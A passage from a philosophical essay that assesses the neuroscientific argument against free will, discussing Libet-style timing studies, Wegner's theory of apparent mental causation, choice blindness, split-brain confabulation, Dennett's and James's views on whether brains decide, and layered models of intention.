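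Experiments are more informative than correlations, because researchers can change the intentions of one group and compare its behaviour with that of another. In such experiments, the change in intentions accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Intentions seem to affect what people do, but much less than the correlations suggest.

Adding an if-then plan has a larger effect. Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined the results of 94 studies in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (2006) and found an average effect of d = 0.65. Here, d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one.

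Gollwitzer and Sheeran think such plans work in two ways. The planned situation comes to mind more easily, so people notice it when it arises. In one experiment, people who had planned where to collect a coupon were quicker to recognise words related to the place, such as "corridor". The planned response also becomes automatic, so people no longer have to work out what to do.

In his 2009 book *Effective Intentions*, Mele uses this research as evidence that conscious intentions affect conduct. One of his examples is a 1997 study by Orbell, Hodgkins and Sheeran of women who intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer in the following month. The researchers had some of the women write down when and where they would do it. Among women with strong intentions, all who had made this plan did the examination, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

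The argument is that the women in both groups had the same goal, and the main difference was that one group had consciously formed a plan. If more of that group then acted, the plans must have been among the causes. This is better evidence about causes than the order of the RP and W, because the researchers changed the intention and observed the result.

This research counts against the broader claim that conscious intentions never affect what people do, but it does not refute step 3 as stated. Step 3 is about intentions that arrive in the last fraction of a second, while implementation intentions are distal intentions, which people form long before any RP. The research partly supports step 3, because people with a plan do not seem to need a conscious intention when it is time to act.

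One could object that unconscious brain activity produced even these results. Forming a plan changes a person's brain as well as their conscious thoughts, and for most of the month the plan is a memory they are not thinking about. These experiments compared people who had a conscious plan with people who had none. To isolate the effect of consciousness, researchers would need a third group who had the same plan without being aware of it.

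Something like this may be possible in simple cases. Kunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which people free to choose between two tasks tended to pick the one an unseen cue had indicated. But it is hard to imagine an unseen cue giving someone a plan for next Monday.

Mele allows for this reply by claiming only that conscious intentions or their physical correlates are among the causes of actions. Whether an intention and its physical correlate are two competing causes is a question about levels of description, which more experiments on planning could not answer.

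### Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation

When an if-then plan works automatically, an intention can cause an act even though the person may have little sense of willing it at the time. The psychologist Daniel Wegner was more interested in the reverse case, in which people feel they caused something they did not.

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving the branch. They argue that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs, because people think about what their bodies will do, see their bodies do it, and infer that the thoughts caused the movement.

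On this theory, the feeling of having willed an act depends on three conditions.

- **Priority.** The thought comes shortly before the act. Someone who thinks of pouring soup over her boss, forgets about it, and does it at a dinner several days later would not feel that the thought had caused the act.
- **Consistency.** The thought matches the act. People who hold a weight on a chain often feel that it swings by itself, because its movements are hard to relate to what they meant their hand to do.
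- **Exclusivity.** The person sees no other likely cause. A hypnotised person whose arm rises may attribute this to the hypnotist.

Wegner and Wheatley suppose that, behind the feeling of willing an act, one unconscious process produces the thought and another produces the act. These processes may or may not be connected. The person cannot observe either of them and notices only that the thought came before the act.

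In an experiment by Wegner and Fuller, students tried to sense a partner's unconscious finger movements and to press "yes" or "no" keys on the partner's behalf. The students heard easy questions and thought the partner could hear them too, but the partner heard nothing and made no relevant movements. The students still gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time, and they credited the partner with 37 per cent of the influence on the answers, although they had produced the answers themselves.

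### The I Spy experiment

To produce the opposite mistake, Wegner and Wheatley had 51 students each share a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both people rested their fingertips on a small board covering the mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty toys from the children's book *I Spy*. After about 30 seconds, music in their headphones was their cue to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0 per cent) to "I intended to make the stop" (100 per cent).

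The student also heard a word on each trial, such as "swan". On four of the trials, the partner had instructions to force the cursor to stop on the toy that the word named. The word came 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the forced stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the partner let the student decide where to stop.

Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52 per cent. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. When students could stop where they liked, they did not stop significantly closer to a toy they had just heard named, so they probably had not helped steer towards it in the forced trials. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people can feel they willed an act that someone else performed.

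The 52 per cent rating is less striking than it seems. Students gave an average rating of only 56 per cent to the stops they really made themselves, and someone who had no idea which person had stopped the board would also choose a point near the middle of the line. The effect of timing is better evidence, but it was modestly significant (p < 0.05), and only eight of the 51 students had usable ratings at all four times.

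It is also unclear what the students got wrong. Many said they had looked for the toys they heard named, so a student who had just found the swan may really have intended to stop there, even though the partner stopped the board. Both people had their fingers on the board, so the student could reasonably feel that they had stopped it together. The experiment fits Wegner's theory, but it doesn't clearly show people feeling that their thoughts caused an act they had no part in.

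### Giving reasons for a choice nobody made

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how well people can explain their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

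Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to about a quarter when the researchers included participants who later said they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, participants explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

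These explanations cannot be correct, because people were explaining a choice they had not made. Their explanations after a swap were also about as detailed and confident as those given without one. This suggests that people may often make up their reasons on the spot, even when nobody has tricked them.

But the swap came after participants had picked a face and pointed to it, so the experiment gives no reason to doubt that their intention to point moved their hand. They were also choosing between strangers' faces with nothing at stake. In the donation experiment, by contrast, people's earlier ratings of the causes predicted their deliberate choices well. People can evidently report something that guides their choices, at least when the choice matters and they report it beforehand.

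### The split-brain interpreter

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found more extreme cases of mistaken explanation in people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. After the operation, researchers can show a picture to only one half.

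In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. The patient then chose related pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He could not give the real reason for the shovel because the speaking half of his brain had not received the snowy scene, but he gave this explanation instead of saying he didn't know.

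Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations the interpreter, and thinks that everyone has one in the left hemisphere. If so, people with intact brains may also explain their acts by working out a plausible story, but these explanations need not usually be wrong. The patient was right about the chicken but wrong about the shovel, because the relevant information about the shovel could not reach the half of his brain that was speaking. Much more of the relevant information is available to that half in an intact brain.

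### From some mistakes to a general claim

These experiments show that people sometimes misjudge what they have caused and why. They do not show that the conscious self never influences what people do, because people could be wrong about the causes of some actions and right about others.

Wegner and Wheatley are inconsistent about whether conscious thoughts cause actions. They write that the experience of will can indicate, though not conclusively, that the mind is causing an action, and that the apparent causes probably match the real ones some of the time. But they also write that it is an error to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions. The evidence supports the first position much better than the second.

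One of Wegner's arguments doesn't rely on counting mistakes. In a later summary of his theory, he says the experience of will comes from the mind interpreting itself, not from the processes it uses to create action. If he is right, people might have the same feeling whether or not their thoughts caused anything, so the feeling alone cannot prove that the thoughts did.

This seems correct, but it is true of causes in general. Wegner and Wheatley compare the experience of will to watching one billiard ball hit another, where the observer sees only that one movement follows the other and infers a cause. An animation can give the same impression when nothing has hit anything, but that doesn't show that real billiard balls never move each other. To find out whether the first ball matters, one can remove it and see whether the second still moves.

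Studies of implementation intentions compare people who have a plan with people who do not, and show that the plan affects what people do. No one has managed the same test for a wish to move that appears a fifth of a second before the wrist moves, because researchers would have to remove the wish without changing the rest of the brain's preparation. The late wish may turn out to have no effect in such cases, but students in Libet's laboratory probably would not have flexed their wrists if they had not agreed to beforehand.

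## Whether the brain's decision and the person's decision are two events

The idea of removing a late wish to move without changing the rest of the brain's preparation makes sense only if the wish is separate from that preparation. Step 4 of the argument against free will depends on a similar assumption, that the brain's decision and the person's decision are two events, when they may be one.

### Four possible relations

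Early brain activity and the conscious self's decision could be related in at least four ways. They could be rival causes, competing to control the action. They could be two stages of one process, in which early activity prepares a choice and the conscious self then approves it. They could be one process described at two levels, just as the hull, masts and cargo all swinging round is the ship turning. Or the brain could decide alone, and the conscious self could learn of the decision afterwards.

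| Relation | What researchers would find if it held | Timing that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival causes | The two sometimes pull in different directions, and changing what the person wants does not change what the brain is preparing | None, since rivals can start in either order |
| Two stages of one process | The early stage often ends without a movement, and the outcome still depends on a later, conscious stage | Awareness that always comes after the point of no return |
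| One process at two levels | The person's deciding never changes without a change in the brain activity that realises it, and this activity varies with the person's reasons | Brain activity that is completely over before the person begins to decide |
| A decision and a later report | Blocking or distorting the awareness leaves the movement as it was | Awareness that comes before the brain's commitment |

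A person can be in conflict with a process in their own brain. After certain kinds of brain damage, some patients have a hand that grabs objects or undoes buttons while they try to hold it back with the other. Nobody in Libet's laboratory reported anything like this. A few students made movements that surprised them, but being surprised by a movement is different from opposing it. The donation experiment also counts against such a conflict, because people nearly always gave the large sum to the cause they had rated much higher.

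The evidence for two stages is better. In the slideshow experiment, the slow shift before a press was a poor predictor of whether a press was coming, and players in the Berlin game could cancel a press after the readiness potential (RP) had begun. So something that happens after the RP starts determines whether the movement occurs. This later step may not have to be conscious, because stop signals that people cannot see also suppress some responses.

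Neuroscientists have often taken Libet's results to show that awareness is only a report. A review in American Scientist of a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares the conscious agent on this view to a bumbling president whose officials let him believe that he started things. Some of what people report forms late, since a beep after the response shifts when they say they decided. But a late and inaccurate report of a decision doesn't show that someone else made it. For example, a goalkeeper may decide to dive left and have no idea when she decided.

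An example from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2015) fits the idea that the brain's decision and the person's decision are one process at two levels. He lay awake one night trying out first sentences for an essay while neurons fired in his brain, and he thinks this neural activity explains both what he wrote and why he has free will. The one-process idea is hard to test, because nobody would ever observe the deciding without some brain activity that realises it. But researchers can test whether the early activity varies with what the person wants, as it should if it partly realises the person's decision. Nobody has shown this for the slow drift in brain activity before a wrist flick.

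The relations can also overlap. One process can have several stages, and each stage can be described both as brain activity and as something the person does.

### What timing can settle

Libet set out to test the idea that the conscious will comes first and starts the brain activity, and the timing evidence counts against it. More precise measurements could also rule out other claims. If awareness always came after the point of no return, the movement could not depend on it. Awareness also could not be a report of the brain's commitment if it came before that commitment. Testing either claim would require timing awareness to within a few tens of milliseconds, which the clock method cannot do.

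Even perfectly accurate timing could not show whether the early activity is part of the person's deciding or something separate that leads up to it. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on that hypothesis. If the activity is part of the deciding, it will nearly always begin before awareness does, because deciding takes time and people probably notice it only once it is well under way. The activity will also nearly always begin before awareness if it is a separate process that sets off the deciding. If the probability is 0.95 either way, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and seeing the activity come first does not change the odds.

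When someone says "I'll take the train", a listener learns the choice only from the last word, but the person who says that word also began the sentence.

Other kinds of evidence could make it more or less likely that the brain's decision and the person's decision are two events. Researchers could give people a reason to prefer one option and see whether the early activity changes. They could also alter the early activity and see whether people still choose the option they have reason to prefer.

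### No finishing line in the brain

All comparisons with the time of awareness assume that awareness has an exact time. In *Time and the Observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) deny this for very short intervals.

Judging which of two signals arrived first requires a finishing line. Light travels much faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process what people see than what they hear. When people press a button in response to a flash or a tone, the difference in processing is 30 to 40 ms, about the time sound takes to travel ten metres. People should therefore respond equally quickly to a flash and a bang from ten metres away. The button press is the finishing line in this comparison, but Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that there is no such line inside the brain. Different areas work out an object's shape, colour and movement at different times, and the results never all come together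 in one place. Dennett and Kinsbourne call the imagined place where the results would meet the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that everything a person perceives passes through the pineal gland on its way to the mind.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's main example is an illusion. A red spot flashes on a screen, and 200 ms later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see one spot that moves and abruptly turns green halfway. The brain had no information about the green spot before the second flash, so it must have added the change of colour afterwards. There seem to be two ways this could happen. Perhaps people consciously saw two still spots, and the brain then rewrote the memory. Or perhaps the brain delayed the conscious experience until it had put together a version with movement. They call the rewriting Orwellian, after the falsified archives in *1984*, and the delayed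 version Stalinesque, after show trials.

Both stories predict the same reports. They also predict the same reaction times, because someone who presses a button in response to red might have done so before becoming conscious of it. The person who saw the spots can't tell which story is true either. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact about which one is true. In their view, the stories differ only in where they draw the line between what happens before consciousness and what happens after it, and no such line exists.

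The same two explanations are possible for an urge to move. A student in Libet's experiment might have been aware of the urge when the RP began and forgotten it at once, or might have become aware of it only later. The neurologist Herbert Jasper raised the possibility of forgetting with Libet, who agreed it was a problem and said no experiment could test it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne also distinguish when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. Suppose Britain signs a peace treaty on day 1 and its soldiers, who have not heard, fight a battle on day 15. The commander in Calcutta learns of the battle on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40, but he knows the treaty came first because the letters are dated. The brain has no dated letters, but it can also work out an order of events that differs from the order in which its signals arrived. W is a judgement that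 an urge coincided with a position of the spot, and the brain may make that judgement well after both.

How much this weakens the argument against free will depends on the interval. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect the usual sense of "before" and "after" to stop applying over periods of up to several hundred milliseconds, but accept that it holds over longer ones, as when someone counting silently to five thinks "one" before "two". Libet's gap of about 350 ms is short enough for their doubts to apply, but the seven seconds or more in advance that a scanner could predict a left or right press slightly better than chance is much too long.

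Even if the exact moment of awareness is not a proper question, Dennett and Kinsbourne's conclusion still allows us to ask when an intention becomes available to guide a movement. They consider the suggestion that a thought becomes conscious when activity across the cortex passes some threshold, and they accept that scientists could in principle time such a change. They deny only that its timing fixes the order in which events seem to the person to happen. A defender of step 4 could agree and still ask whether the brain had committed to a movement before the change took place. Whatever one thinks about awareness, the content of an intention has to be present in the brain early enough to affect the movement. Dennett and Kinsbourne say the same about speech. If someone sees a dog and says "dog", and speaking takes about 100 ms to carry out, the brain must have identified the dog at least 100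 ms before the word.

### The slide projector that seemed to know

In a talk in 1963, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter described an experiment on patients with electrodes in the motor cortex. Each patient looked through slides and pressed a button to move to the next one. The button was a dummy, and the projector was actually responding to a burst of activity in the patient's motor cortex. The startled patients said that the slide changed just as they were about to press the button but before they had decided to. Some then found themselves pressing it anyway and worried that the projector would skip a slide.

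Dennett and Kinsbourne suggest that people expect to see a new slide a certain time after they decide to change it, and that this one came early. This would explain the effect without assuming that the machine detected a decision in the brain before the person had decided. Grey Walter could have measured the mismatch by adding a delay and lengthening it until the effect disappeared, but apparently he never did. Even then, the delay would have measured what the patients expected, not when they became conscious of deciding.

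The patients reported feeling that the projector had run ahead of something they were already doing. If the signal had been unrelated to their deciding, the slides would have seemed to change at random. Their reports fit the idea that the early activity was part of their own deciding. But the evidence comes from an account of a talk, and the patients may have been making sense of a confusing moment afterwards.

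### Shrinking the self

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argues that people mistake an event in a person's own brain for somebody else's decision because they imagine the self as much too small. One of the book's headings is "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything". Someone raising an arm may think of the arm as equipment that obeys orders, then of the motor cortex as equipment that sends them and of memory as equipment that supplies the reasons. The self is then left as a point with nothing inside it, and everything the brain does before that point becomes aware looks like someone else's work.

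Dennett thinks the self is spread over much of the brain and needs time to do things, so it can be partway through deciding before it can report a decision. He makes a similar point about Libet's clock. Signals from the clock reach the visual cortex within about ten milliseconds of leaving the eye, but people are not located in their visual cortex, so we can't say how much longer the signals take to reach "you".

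In *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, Nahmias imagines a news story announcing that the reader's brain made the decision to read it. This sounds alarming only if one thinks of the brain as separate from oneself. Few people would worry to hear that their legs do their walking, because they think of their legs as part of themselves.

The philosopher Stephen Morris rejects Dennett's defence of free will. He holds that people control an action only if it results in some way from a conscious decision, and defining the self more broadly does not make more of it conscious. In Morris's example against Nahmias, two men stand outside a bank with the same conscious plan to rob it. Without any conscious willing, one man's brain makes him go through with it and the other's makes him go home. Morris thinks neither man acts of his own free will.

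The example doesn't say why the two brains differed, and a great deal depends on the reason. If the second man went home because he was afraid of prison, "his brain made him go home" is a strange way of saying that he lost his nerve. If a chance fluctuation sent him home, Morris's verdict is more convincing. Morris is also right that a larger self does not by itself make an unconscious decision free. Whether such a decision is free depends on step 6, the claim that free will requires conscious initiation. Dennett's diagnosis does remove the reason for counting two deciders.

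### Persons decide, brains do not

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the phrase "the brain decides". In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that the person decides, not the brain. A car needs its engine to overtake a lorry, but the engine does not overtake anything. They say that crediting the brain with decisions commits the mereological fallacy, which is to credit a part with something that only the whole can do. The name comes from mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that words such as "decide" get their meaning from what living creatures do and say, such as hesitating and then having second thoughts, and nobody has seen a brain do these things.

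If they are right, only one decision took place before each wrist flick, and the student made it. But the argument against free will can be made without saying that the brain decides. One can say instead that before the student was aware of anything, activity in the brain had already settled that the wrist would move. This claim doesn't attribute human abilities to the brain, and it is just as worrying if it is true.

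Dennett replied to them in 2007, agreeing that persons are not parts of their brains. He pointed out that he had drawn this distinction himself in 1969, when he separated personal from subpersonal explanation. A personal explanation gives what the person wanted, thought or felt, while a subpersonal one describes what parts of the person did. If someone is asked why she pulled her hand off the stove, she can answer that it hurt, and there may be nothing to add at the personal level. A subpersonal answer would describe her nerves and reflexes.

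He defended using mental words for parts of a brain. People usefully describe a chess computer as looking for a way to protect its queen, and in his view parts of the brain likewise do simpler things that resemble judging and deciding. Scientists can then explain a person's abilities by breaking them down into less impressive ones, and then into simpler ones still, until they reach parts that a machine could replace. The explanation fails only if some part has to be as clever as the whole person, because that part's cleverness would still need explaining.

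Dennett seems to have the better of this exchange, since a rule about the normal use of a word cannot show that neuroscientists may not extend it. They do have to say what they mean by the extended word, however. Schurger and colleagues mean the brain's commitment to move, which is a perfectly good subpersonal event. "The brain decided before the person did" takes its first half from the subpersonal story and its second half from the personal one, and then treats the two as entries on one list. To show that there were two decisions, one would need some further reason to think that the commitment did not help to make up the student's deciding. (Whether the personal and subpersonal stories compete as causes is a separate problem.)

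### A brain without a decision stage

The psychologist Tom James thinks that neuroscientists should stop looking for decisions in the brain. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), a preprint of a paper that the Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience published in 2026, he argues against the "sandwich" model, in which the brain first senses, then thinks and decides, and then acts.

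James gives the example of a customer ordering in a restaurant. The customer reads the menu, thinks and points to a dish, which seems to fit the model of deciding before acting. While reading, the customer also makes dozens of eye movements, each to one place among many. Pointing shifts the body's weight, so muscles in the trunk adjust to keep it upright. All of these are selections among alternatives, but nobody supposes that a separate act of deciding comes before each one. James thinks brains select actions through many loops between sensing and moving, which run at the same time and affect one another.

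He also describes a robot with a few simple rules. In the version Nield (2026) reports in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*, the robot turns towards its targets and avoids collisions, so it travels along walls. It looks as if it has chosen a strategy, but its builders gave it nothing that makes choices. James does not deny that people make decisions. According to Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he thinks the word "decision" usefully describes behaviour but does not name a process that produces it.

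If he is right, the argument against free will fails at step 1, since the brain makes no early decision for the person to learn about. But his own conclusion, that decisions never cause actions, is no more favourable to conscious choice. He borrows an analogy from Dennett. An object's centre of gravity is a description of how its mass is spread out, and the only way to move the centre of gravity is to move some of the mass. He says a decision is likewise a description of what neurons are doing. He adds that neural activity causes both the decision and the action, so the two occur together without either causing the other.

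The claim that a decision is a description of neural activity does not fit with James's treatment of decisions and actions as two effects of one cause. A description of the activity is not a further effect of it, just as an object's centre of gravity is not a second thing that its mass produces. James also cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of a category mistake, saying that a university cannot send for the police, although its president can. In Ryle's own example, a visitor sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. By that standard, James makes the same mistake when he counts the decision as one more event beside the neural ones.

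His denial of a separate stage is easier to accept than his conclusion about causes, but it is still a proposal, and he reports no experiments of his own. He also limits it to simple tasks, excluding long periods of reasoning. Some findings suggest that brains pass through something like a decision. Fong and colleagues found a signal that rose to about the same level before each free choice. The University of Utah's *When a rat makes up its mind, these neuroscientists know* (2025) describes research in which activity in rats' frontal cortex revealed when the brain committed to a choice and began to ignore new information.

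A moment of commitment does not require a separate place or mechanism for deciding, just as water freezes at a definite point without a special part that does the freezing. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) investigates the idea that deciding and acting are two modes of a single system.

### Which brain processes are the person's own

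The quickest way to deny that there are two decisions is to say that people are their brains. The neurologist Mark Hallett takes this position in MDedge's *Neuronal Recordings Predict Decision to Move*. He argues that the brain generates the mind, so "what the brain is doing, we are doing". In his view, the decision to make a spontaneous movement arises unconsciously but is still the person's own, and the movement is free if the brain chooses it without outside coercion.

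This argument is too simple. Without any outside coercion, the brain also regulates the heartbeat, widens the pupils in the dark, keeps a sleeping person breathing and produces the movements of an epileptic seizure, and nobody decides to do these things. Hallett could answer that the brain isn't choosing in these cases, but that answer requires an account of what makes a brain process a choice, which "we are our brains" does not provide.

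Hallett himself mentions a harder case. Patients with psychogenic movement disorders make movements that look voluntary to a neurologist, but they experience them as involuntary. Their brains produce the movements, and nobody forces the patients to move. If that were enough to make the movements their own actions, the patients would be wrong to say that they are not doing it. They may be wrong, but one would want a better reason to think so than the cause being in their brains.

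Some criterion therefore has to separate the processes that count as a person's deciding from the rest of what a brain does. Awareness alone is a poor criterion, because people are fully aware of their hiccups without deciding to have them, while someone arriving at work may hardly notice unlocking the door as usual. Breathing suggests that a better criterion is whether the process responds to what the person wants and has reason to do. The brain keeps breathing going during sleep, but a swimmer can use the same muscles to hold her breath because she has a reason to.

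By this test, a student in Libet's laboratory decided to flick a wrist, because the student would have kept still if asked to. If noise settled the exact moment, as in the stochastic accumulator model, the noise was not a second decider, because it does not respond to reasons. A full account would also have to explain how a brain comes to have processes that respond to reasons, which theories of control at several levels try to do.

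### What most people think

Ordinary opinion seems to draw the line in much the same place. In his 2012 book *Free Will*, the writer Sam Harris describes a future scanner that reveals people's choices before they are aware of them, and he expects readers to conclude that free will is an illusion. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether people react this way by describing technology that could predict every decision perfectly from earlier brain activity. Most people did not think the technology ruled out free will unless it also allowed others to manipulate the decisions. Responses were similar when the story stressed that the mind is physical, and when it replaced the scanner with mind-readers and suggested that the mind is not physical.

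The detailed figures come from a companion study in Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*. Students read about Jill, who wears a brain scanner in a lightweight cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions with 100 per cent accuracy before she is aware of making them, including how she will vote in an election and when she will try to trick them by changing her mind. Of the 147 students, 122 passed the checks on attention and understanding. Among these, 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote and 85 per cent that she was the cause of it. Only 12 per cent agreed that people would have no free will if the technology existed.

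Eighty per cent of these students thought that such a scanner was possible, so most were not simply rejecting the story. About two-thirds also agreed that it would show that particular brain states cause each decision. Judgements about Jill's freedom also depended on whether the neuroscientists interfered. In another version, with 166 participants, they could secretly change her brain activity and so her decisions. When they did, 80 per cent said that she lacked free will.

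Nahmias and Thompson think that people deny free will when they believe an action's causes bypassed the person's reasons. Only about a fifth of the students thought that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did, and those who did tended to doubt her freedom (r = 0.59). On this explanation, most readers assumed that the scanner was picking up the brain activity that made up her reasons. They treated her brain's activity and her deciding as one process, or at least not as competing causes.

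Belief in a soul seems to matter less to people's views about free will than one might expect. In a sample of 330 Americans, 82 per cent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30 per cent agreed that people without non-physical souls would lack free will.

These opinions cannot show that step 4 is false. They make it harder to claim that the ordinary idea of free will requires a self separate from the brain, though students in critical thinking classes at one American university are a narrow sample. The story's wording is a bigger concern. The neuroscientists see that Jill "is about to decide" how to vote, so she has not yet made the decision. The argument against free will supposes instead that the decision is already over when the person becomes aware of it. Readers might accept that their decisions can be predicted perfectly but still object to learning that they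 become aware of them only afterward.

Nahmias and Thompson propose a follow-up in which the scanner predicts what people will do regardless of what they experience themselves thinking or wanting. They expect many more people to deny free will in this scenario. It would also be closer to what the argument against free will claims about a wrist flick, since that case involved no political opinions that a scanner could detect.

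## The conscious self as a higher layer of control

If a brain process counts as a person's deciding because it responds to the person's wants and reasons, something must connect it to those wants and reasons. Theories of layered control try to explain this connection by proposing that slower processes, which draw on more information, set goals and limits for faster ones. The conscious self could be one of these slower processes, combining the results of many simpler processes and restricting what they do next.

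### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

In *The phenomenology of action* (2008), the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie adds motor intentions to the distal and proximal intentions that Mele distinguishes. A motor intention represents a movement, such as reaching for and gripping a particular cup, in the form the motor system needs to carry it out. In her model, distal intentions produce proximal ones, which produce motor ones.

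| Intention | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | Control during the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | Desires, beliefs, values and other plans | The person settles on a goal and works out how to reach it | A general plan, with many details still open | Keeps the action in line with the person's reasons |
| Proximal | The plan, the scene as the person perceives it, and memory of how to move | The person fits the plan to the situation and decides to start | An intention to do this, here and now | Adjusts the action to what the person notices |
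| Motor | A target, an action to perform on it, and visual details | The motor system selects a movement and sets its force and direction | Commands to the muscles | Makes fast corrections, mostly without awareness |

The top row draws heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of plans. Someone who decides to go to a conference stops deliberating about whether to go and starts working out how to get there. They and their colleagues can also plan other commitments around the trip. In Bratman's theory, a present intention replaces the earlier intention about the future when the time comes to act. Pacherie thinks the earlier intention remains active during the action, so that a traveller who hears on the way that the conference has been cancelled can turn back.

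Higher levels of control leave many details of a movement to lower levels. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, argue that an intention to pick up a cup does not fix the grip, the force or the angle of the hand. It makes some movements more likely than others, probably by directing attention, and the motor system sets the rest. The goal still affects these details, since people grip a cup one way to drink from it and another way to turn it upside down.

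The motor level can also act before the other levels do. In an experiment that Pacherie describes, people pointed at a green target. They were supposed to follow it if it jumped but stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When it did both, they sometimes corrected their movement very quickly and pointed at the new position instead of stopping.

A routine action can start from a motor intention alone, and the person may then notice it and decide to carry on. This matters for step 3 of the argument against free will, because an intention that arrives too late to start an action could still be the reason it continues. It makes little difference for a wrist flick, which is over too quickly, but more for a longer action such as driving to work.

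An intention can also cause the movement it is about without that movement being the person's own action. Mylopoulos and Pacherie borrow an example in which John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but when he reaches his beloved he is so overcome that his legs give way. His intention caused him to sink to his knees, but he did not kneel. They suggest that no motor intention guided the movement. If so, whether a movement is the person's own action depends on how the levels guide it as well as on which event came first.

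### What, when and whether

In 2008 the neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard divided intentional action into three decisions instead of levels: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. They proposed that these decisions are partly separate processes in the brain, which turn the person's reasons and situation into a particular action at a particular time, or into no action. In most experiments, participants make only some of these decisions. Libet's students chose when to move but not which movement to make, while the participants in Soon's scanner study chose both.

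Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, tested the proposal by combining 15 brain-imaging studies. Along the inner surface of the frontal lobes, activity related to "whether" tended to lie further forward than activity related to "what" or "when". Each of the three also involved other brain areas. The evidence is limited, because only five studies looked at timing and some of the clusters contained just three points of activity.

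A much larger database showed a similar division, but mostly in tasks where people responded to signals. The three processes therefore seem to be general parts of how people select and stop actions, including when they act on their own intentions. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* treats them as phases of one extended process of intending.

Different things can determine different parts or phases of a decision. For example, a person's plan could determine what they do while chance determines when they do it. The question of who decided would then have no single answer.

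### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt added a layer that concerns desires themselves. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. In Frankfurt's example, an unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and wants to act on the desire to stay clean. If this volition is effective, the addict stays clean. Frankfurt called someone who has no second-order volitions a wanton.

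In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, the psychologist Paul Verschure (2026) reads this as the first of several proposals for a single control system. Gary Watson then based the upper layer on the person's values, because a second-order desire could be as arbitrary as any other desire. Bratman added plans, which make the control last over time. Without them, a person could endorse one desire at noon and the opposite one five minutes later.

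Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, describe second-order control as something people build through practice. They cite Aristotle's view that people become braver by repeatedly doing brave things. On their account, free will is a trait that people have to different degrees, and no single choice can show whether someone has it. They assume that free will is compatible with determinism, so they defend it only against the argument from neuroscience.

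### Bringing the information together

Large-scale order can arise without anything representing the whole. A flock of starlings, for example, turns together because each bird responds to its neighbours. In *Self-organization and Self-governance*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael contrasts such self-organised systems with self-governed ones. Her example of a self-governed system is a ship, including its crew and instruments, that navigates by map. The crew combine instrument readings to locate the ship on the map, then use the map to set a course for the whole ship. A person's counterpart to the map would be a model of their own situation, which they use to decide what to do.

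Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, suggests how a brain might pool information in this way. The brain has many specialised systems that can work independently. *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (Gillon, 2025) summarises the theory as the spread of selected information to these systems. A person can then remember the information, talk about it and use it in planning. According to the theory, this wide availability makes the information conscious.

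Brain activity seems to take time to spread. Even pictures that people do not notice produce early responses in the brain. *The performance of mind* describes an experiment in which responses to noticed and unnoticed stimuli began to differ after about 270 ms, as activity spread through a wide network of areas. If an urge to move takes as long to spread, people would notice it well after it began. But the experiment was about seeing, and its result may not apply to urges.

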